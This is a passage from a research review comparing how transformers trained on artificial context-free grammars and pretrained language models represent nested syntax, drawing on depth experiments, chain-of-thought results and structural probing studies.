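| Six clauses, direct answer | 80.9 | 43.0 |
| Six clauses, with reasoning | 94.6 | 91.9 |

The plausible and implausible sentences have the same structure, so the 38-point gap in the middle row suggests that the model often relied on meaning when the syntax became too deep. Reasoning nearly closed the gap. The design does not isolate depth, because each added clause brings at least four more words and another participant, and there are no right-branching sentences of the same length. A pilot with 24 people, three for each sentence, gave results too irregular for a firm comparison. Their accuracy on the plausible sentences was 83, 67, 39 and 72 percent at one, two, three and four clauses.

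### Answering at once and working in steps

Schulz and colleagues also tested ChatGPT on arithmetic. A GPT-5-series Instant model solved all five shallow expressions, each a sum of 50 short terms, but only two of five expressions with seven levels of brackets. If both kinds were equally hard, all three errors would fall on the deep expressions by chance one time in twelve. The deep expressions also involve harder fractions: the answer to one printed example has a denominator of 448,320,600, compared with 1,260 for the shallow example. The Thinking version solved every expression in three to four minutes, possibly by using a calculator or a program.

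Larger tests on other models confirm a substantial difference between answering at once and working in steps. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) reports tests of eight open-weight models on chains of nested function calls, in which each function adds a small number to the result of the one inside it. At depth eight, the models gave at most 15 percent correct answers when asked for the final value in a single model call. When a program split the chain and asked for one level per model call, they scored between 43 and 99 percent. Listing the order of the functions in advance changed single-call accuracy by at most nine percentage points on average, so working out the order was not the main difficulty.

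A similar division of labor raised the accuracy of He's networks at depth twelve from 51.8 to 66.7 percent. One network located the parts of a Boolean expression that were ready to evaluate, another replaced them with their values, and a program repeated the cycle.

A model can also do the division itself by writing out intermediate steps, which is called chain of thought. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) reports results for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming problems, grouped by how deeply the code nests. Without written steps, accuracy fell from 28.6 percent on the shallowest problems to zero at depths of four to six. With written steps, it fell from 95.2 to 86.2 percent over the same range.

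*Exploration of Fast-Slow Latent Recurrence for Train-Short, Test-Long Generalization* (2026) gives an example in which Claude Opus 4.5 was told to output, after every character, the bracket due to close. The model wrote out a stack in its reasoning and updated it step by step. Because the model can reread this record of open brackets as it generates later tokens, the number of layers no longer limits how many updates it can make in sequence. However, the text becomes much longer, and any step can go wrong. Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill models on four tasks with written reasoning, including checking sequences of up to 500 brackets. The chance of success declined roughly exponentially with input length, but more slowly for larger models.

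Stronger reasoning models also have difficulty with depth. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) tests models on yes-or-no questions that require chains of logical deduction. GPT-5.5 stayed accurate up to 16 steps and declined at 20 to 22. Claude Opus 4.7 did about as well through 12 steps but was close to chance at 22. Both models have since had successors. In *CombEval* (2026), accuracy on counting problems fell as nested operations increased from one to four, though GPT-5.5's accuracy fell less than most models'.

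Writing programs in an unfamiliar grammar is closer to the synthetic experiments. In *Diagnosing CFG Interpretation in LLMs*, Li, Chen and Yu (2026) gave models the rules of a new robot-control language in the prompt, with meaningless strings as keywords, and asked them to translate instructions into it. When the programs had up to ten levels of nesting and the models reasoned in writing, 38 percent of GPT-5.2's programs were grammatical and 10 percent had the right structure. For the best model, DeepSeek-V3.2, the figures were 68.5 and 39.5 percent.

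Li and colleagues varied the depth for one model, Mimo-V2-flash. As depth increased from 2 to 20, the share of grammatical programs fell from 42 to 10 percent, and the share with the right structure fell from 39 to 0.5 percent. When the model did not write out its reasoning, only 9.5 percent of programs were grammatical even at depth 2. Raising the depth limit also allows longer programs with more branches. Removing all "else" branches at depth 10 raised the share with the right structure from 9 to 15 percent.

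The deduction and counting tests also fail to separate depth from problem size. Deeper deduction questions are longer, and each extra level in *CombEval* adds an operation. To isolate the effect of depth, the tests would need shallow problems with as many tokens and operations as the deep ones, like the rows of short groups that Schulz and colleagues gave their small network.

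## Comparison with the syntax found in pretrained language models

Researchers recovered parse trees from BERT's hidden states several years before Allen-Zhu and Li trained networks on cfg3f. Those results made it plausible that networks learn syntax by predicting words. But the studies of English use different kinds of trees and probes from the cfg3f work, and English words offer cues that cfg3f's digits lack, so similar scores can have different causes.

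### Distances, directions and constituents

Most probes of English models look for dependency trees, which have no nonterminals and link the words directly. In "The cat chases the mouse", links run from the verb to "cat" and "mouse", and from each noun to its "the". "Cat" is therefore one step from "chases" and two from "mouse". In 2019, Hewitt and Manning introduced the structural probe, which learns a matrix B such that

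```
number of steps between words i and j  ≈  ‖ B (hᵢ − hⱼ) ‖²
```

where hᵢ is the hidden state of word i. Joining all the words by the links with the smallest total distance gives a predicted tree, and the usual score is the percentage of true links it contains.

These distances don't show which noun is the subject. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2024) uses direction as well as distance. Its probe also learns to make the differences hᵢ − hⱼ parallel for pairs of words in the same relation, such as verb and subject, and perpendicular for pairs in different relations. The probe recovers 70.2 percent of links from BERT-large, 62.9 percent from Llama-2-7B and 60.6 percent from Mistral-7B, where a link counts only if its type and direction are also correct.

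Diego-Simón and colleagues tested how well direction encodes the type of relation by measuring how often two relations of the same type are more alike in direction than two of different types. They found 95 percent with the probe, and 50 percent, or chance, when they trained the probe on a network with random weights. The trained network's hidden states score 80 percent without any probe, probably because words of the same part of speech lie close together. Some of the probe's success with relation types may therefore reflect word categories rather than sentence structure.

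Constituency trees are closer than dependency trees to the trees in the grammar experiments, and they contain more information. In *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models*, Arps, Samih and colleagues (2022) found that constituency trees for the Penn Treebank contain 97 percent of the word groups in the dependency trees, but the dependency trees contain only 54 percent of the word groups in the constituency trees.

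*Parsing as Pretraining* (Vilares, Strzyz and colleagues, 2020) trains a classifier to predict a label for each word, and the constituency tree can be rebuilt from these labels. Each label describes the constituents that a word shares with the next word. In a sentence that begins "The future is", "The" and "future" share the sentence and a noun phrase, while "future" and "is" share only the sentence. A single layer on top of a pretrained network reached an F1 of 93.5 on the Penn Treebank with this method, but only when training could also change the pretrained weights, so the score doesn't show what the network had already encoded.

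Arps and colleagues used a proper probe, with linear classifiers and frozen model weights. It reached a labelled F1 of 82.6 on RoBERTa, compared with 51.4 on a network with BERT's word embeddings and random weights everywhere else. The middle layers contributed most.

### From readable trees to grammatical behavior

Later work has tested whether these trees matter to what a model does. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* compares 32 models of up to 8 billion parameters on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. A model succeeds on a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. Differences in the structural probe's scores explain about 5 percent of the differences in how often models succeed, which is not statistically significant. On difficult agreement sentences, where the probe succeeds if it links the subject to the verb, the probe and the model both succeed or both fail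 only 40 to 60 percent of the time.

This shows that probe scores are a poor way to rank models by how well they handle grammar. It doesn't show that the models ignore syntactic structure, because a comparison between models depends on how much they differ, and a probe can miss information that a model uses. Probe scores are also a poor guide on cfg3f, where the network with fixed attention matches the scores of the one with relative attention but predicts less accurately.

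Researchers have also begun to look for units smaller than whole trees. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few features from a dictionary that may contain millions. Researchers can then change one feature and measure the effect on the output, or use gradients to estimate that effect for many features at once. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) uses this approach to find features for grammatical concepts across languages. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) treats each feature as a step in a causal chain from the prompt to the next-word probabilities.

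This method can supply the causal evidence that most probing studies lack. But unlike a chart entry, a feature for "plural" isn't tied to a span. That feature could be causally important whether the model finds the subject by parsing or by picking a nearby noun.

### Word meaning as a confound

In "She ate the pasta with a fork", the last phrase modifies "ate", but if "sauce" replaces "fork", it modifies "pasta". A probe that parses both sentences correctly may be relying on an association between forks and eating.

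Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, tested for this with sentences in the style of Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky". They replaced many of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in a treebank with invented words that had suitable English endings, and left the trees unchanged. They trained two kinds of probe on normal sentences and tested them on the nonsense sentences.

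Scores fell for BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. With the probe that learns to predict whole trees, they fell by an average of 15.4 percentage points, though BERT still scored 20.4 points above the best baseline. With the structural probe, BERT's lead over a baseline that ignores the words shrank by 53 percent and RoBERTa's by 77 percent. GPT-2 scored slightly below a rule that links each word to the next.

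These losses have at least two possible causes, because an invented word lacks meaning and also gives the network less evidence of its part of speech, which a parser needs. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell add that the probes themselves may cause the losses, since they were never trained on such sentences. Arps and colleagues avoided unfamiliar words by swapping in real words from similar syntactic contexts, which gave sentences like "Mr. Vinken is growth without Elsevier Hills". Probe scores remained high, so Arps and colleagues conclude that the models encode constituency separately from meaning. Their control is less severe, because it replaces at most two thirds of the words and the rest can still provide clues.

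*Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up study of the dependency probes, found that their accuracy hardly depends on how predictable the linked words are. The researchers expect the probes to work better on nonsense than on long or deeply nested links. But predictability is an imperfect stand-in for meaning, because a word can be surprising and still fit the meaning of the word it is linked to, as "fork" fits "ate".

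Meaning may also contribute to the best scores. The probe on RoBERTa scored 82.6, while inside-outside with Zhao and colleagues' treebank grammar scored 78.8. The two studies prepare and score sentences differently, but if the gap is real, RoBERTa's hidden states contain clues to structure that the grammar cannot express, perhaps associations between particular words.

### What artificial grammars put in its place

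In a context-free grammar, a word in one constituent can make a word in another more likely only through the nonterminals above them, as with "ate" and "fork". In cfg3f, single digits also give almost no information about the parse, so whatever a probe finds must come from the rules.

But other shortcuts become more important. The untrained network's high score near the root showed that position is one of them. English has a weaker version of this problem. One of Hall Maudslay and Cotterell's baselines predicts the most common links for a sentence of a given length without using the words, and it is hard to beat on nonsense sentences.

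The design of the task is a harder confound to remove. A network trained on cfg3f has nothing to learn except the grammar, and it sees billions of tokens from that one grammar. A model of English also has to learn facts, style and word meanings, and it can improve many of its predictions without parsing. Comparing probes on trained and untrained networks doesn't show how likely training is to produce representations of parse trees when they are only one of many useful things to learn.

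### The two bodies of evidence side by side

| | Networks trained on cfg3f | Pretrained models of English |
|---|---|---|
| Structure recovered | the nonterminal above each token on every level | mostly links between words, sometimes constituents |
| Probe score | 93 to 100 percent of ancestors (relative attention) | 61 to 70 percent of labelled links, F1 of 82.6 for constituents |
| Score without training | 45 to 71 percent | F1 of 51.4 for constituents |
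| Layers probed | last | middle layers score highest |
| Better training method, by probe score | next-token | masked |
| Global ambiguity | slight, and possible to calculate | common, with no exact way to calculate it |
| Typical length | about 250 tokens | 15 to 25 words |

The scores in the second row measure different things, so the gap between the columns doesn't show that English models encode syntax less well. Researchers can calculate what a perfect probe of a perfect model would score on an artificial grammar, but nobody knows what it would score on a treebank.

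Results by layer are also hard to compare. Allen-Zhu and Li could decode nonterminals from the output of the last layer, whereas in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* most models' probing scores peak in the first half of the network. One possible reason is that an English model must choose among tens of thousands of tokens, which may leave less room for other information in its last layer, while a model trained on cfg3f chooses among only three digits. Probing every layer of a network trained on a grammar with a large vocabulary would test this.

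The most striking disagreement between the synthetic and English results concerns masked training. On cfg3f, the probe recovers much more of the upper tree from the next-token model than from DeBERTa. On English, BERT-large outscores Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B with about a twentieth of their parameters. Sentence length may explain much of this difference. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that masked models learn only the rules for about twenty neighboring tokens. Such a model could still encode nearly all of a typical web sentence's tree in Diego-Simón and colleagues' experiments, because those sentences average 15 words. Masked models also have an advantage with dependency links, because a word's hidden state can reflect a head that comes later in the sentence.

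Length also affects probe accuracy within English. Diego-Simón and colleagues report that placing the verb three words from its subject, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", lowers accuracy by about 40 percentage points. The subject-verb link in the innermost clause of a center-embedded sentence also becomes harder to recover as nesting increases, even though the two words stay adjacent. These results look much worse than those for cfg3f, where constituents can span a hundred tokens. But most links in the probe's training sentences join neighboring words, so the probe may have learned to favor short distances regardless of what the model encodes.

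Some of the probe's errors look like effects of local ambiguity. In "The mouse by the cat moves", the probe tends to link "moves" to both "mouse" and "cat". It does this more often when the nearer noun agrees with the verb in number, as it does here, where "the cat moves" would be grammatical by itself. The hidden states might contain both analyses, as a chart would, or the probe might be biased toward the nearer noun. The probe's labels, like those in the grammar experiments, come only from the correct tree, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

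A model needs only about 135,000 parameters to learn Allen-Zhu and Li's treebank-derived grammar well, but several hundred times as many for cfg3f. A model of real text must also work out each word's part of speech, which the treebank grammar supplies directly, and this may be much of the difficulty. Still, the comparison suggests that pretrained models have far more capacity than ordinary English syntax requires, and that they may be able to handle it without the elaborate computation that cfg3f demands.

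### A shared layout of the layers

By the middle layers of Parley's networks, the most abstract symbols are readable, and the later layers refine the prediction. Parley compares this with the layout of large language models, citing *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) among others.

Kervadec and colleagues treat a model's computation as a graph in which each connection carries one vector, for example from one token to another through one attention head. For a 100-token input to a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, the graph has about five million connections. They keep the connections whose vectors are largest relative to the others entering the same point, delete the rest, and measure how much the output changes. They tested ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

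About 0.1 percent of the connections are enough to recover the most probable next token. In Qwen3-14B, early and early-middle layers supply 80 percent of these connections. With 1 percent of the connections, the reduced models recover 40 to 60 percent of the probability. Beyond that, recovery improves slowly, with the gains coming increasingly from attention in later layers.

The later layers therefore refine the prediction in both cases, but the parallel is otherwise weak. Kervadec and colleagues did not test for syntax. The small core lies mainly in the early layers rather than the middle, and seems sufficient mostly for shallow regularities, such as predicting frequent words, rather than for anything like the hidden symbols in Parley's networks. The refinement also differs, since the later layers in Parley's networks use the whole tree to help choose the right token, while those in Kervadec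 and colleagues' models fill in the less probable alternatives.

Estimates of how dense a language model's computation is depend on the method. A few months earlier, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse or Dense?*, used another estimator and concluded that language models' computation is generally dense. The later method selects connections by size, but the largest connections aren't necessarily the most important.

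Even if the measurements agreed, a similar profile would be weak evidence about parsing, because a network that takes in tokens and predicts tokens has to do any more abstract work somewhere in between. Parley's control is more informative. His networks showed no separate second half when all strings had the same tree shape, which links the layout to uncertainty about constituents in his grammar. A comparable test in English would have to show that the middle layers determine a sentence's structure and that the later layers depend on the result.

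### Which sentences teach hierarchical rules

A network can fit its training data without using a tree, and what it does instead depends on the data. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) studied this in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, using small transformers trained on English-like sentences from a context-free grammar with a 72-word vocabulary.

In one task, the network turns a statement into a question. For "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", the correct question starts with "does". The English rule is to move the main clause's auxiliary verb, but moving the first auxiliary in the sentence gives the same result here and in all the training questions. The two rules give different results only on test sentences such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where the first auxiliary belongs to the relative clause.

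The networks also had to copy some statements unchanged, and Qin and colleagues varied only these. When none of the copied statements were center-embedded, all 50 training runs failed to learn the hierarchical rule, and adding statements with right-branching clauses made no difference. When all of them were center-embedded, most networks moved the correct verb, although no training question had required the hierarchical rule. Every network scored 100 percent on new questions like those in training, so this score did not indicate which rule a network had learned.

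A second task, changing verbs from past to present tense, gave a similar result. When 5 percent of the training sentences had center embedding, most networks made the verb agree with the nearest noun. As that share rose to 50 percent, most came to make it agree with the subject. A likely reason is that the nearest noun in a center-embedded sentence is often not the subject, so a network that tracks the syntax tree can predict the verbs more simply.

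Mixed data produced unstable results. Some runs kept switching between the two rules, and the networks that settled on one answered either all or none of the test questions correctly, depending on their random starting weights. Training sets with few distinct tree shapes led networks to memorize sentence patterns instead of learning either rule. The dependence on starting weights is a reason for caution about the cfg3f results too, because Allen-Zhu and Li trained each network only once.

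The sentences in these experiments are still artificial, but the experiments suggest measuring how often natural text contains constructions that a rule based on word order gets wrong. Center embedding is one such construction, but sentences with even three levels of it are rare.

In *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models*, Hu, Gauthier and colleagues (2020) trained several kinds of model on 1 to 42 million tokens of news and gave them 34 sets of syntactic tests. Models with lower perplexity, and so lower loss, were not reliably better at syntax, and the type of model mattered more than the amount of data. One model trained on parse trees as well as words matched a purely sequential model trained on about 100 times as many tokens.

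### Carrying conclusions over to language models

Artificial grammars are a harder test than English, which is the best argument for applying their results to language models. The architecture and training objective are essentially the same, and the training data doesn't mark the trees in either case. If a network the size of GPT-2 small can discover six levels of hidden structure in strings of 250 digits, a much larger model should be able to discover the structure of a 20-word sentence whose words already reveal most of their categories. As this argument predicts, probes recover trees from English models much more accurately than from random networks. Networks can also learn hidden structure without word meaning, which answers the objection that the English results could be due entirely to meaning.

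The best argument against generalizing from cfg3f to English is that Allen-Zhu and Li designed cfg3f so that shortcuts would fail, while English offers several, including meaning, adjacency and common phrases. Qin and colleagues' networks adopted a shortcut in all 50 runs when the data allowed it. Evidence that a transformer does something like dynamic programming when little else works is therefore weak evidence that it does so when simpler methods are nearly as good.

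The first argument supports claims about what transformers can learn, while the second undermines claims about the method a particular language model uses. The second argument still applies to models trained on code, because a greedy parser is enough for languages such as Python.
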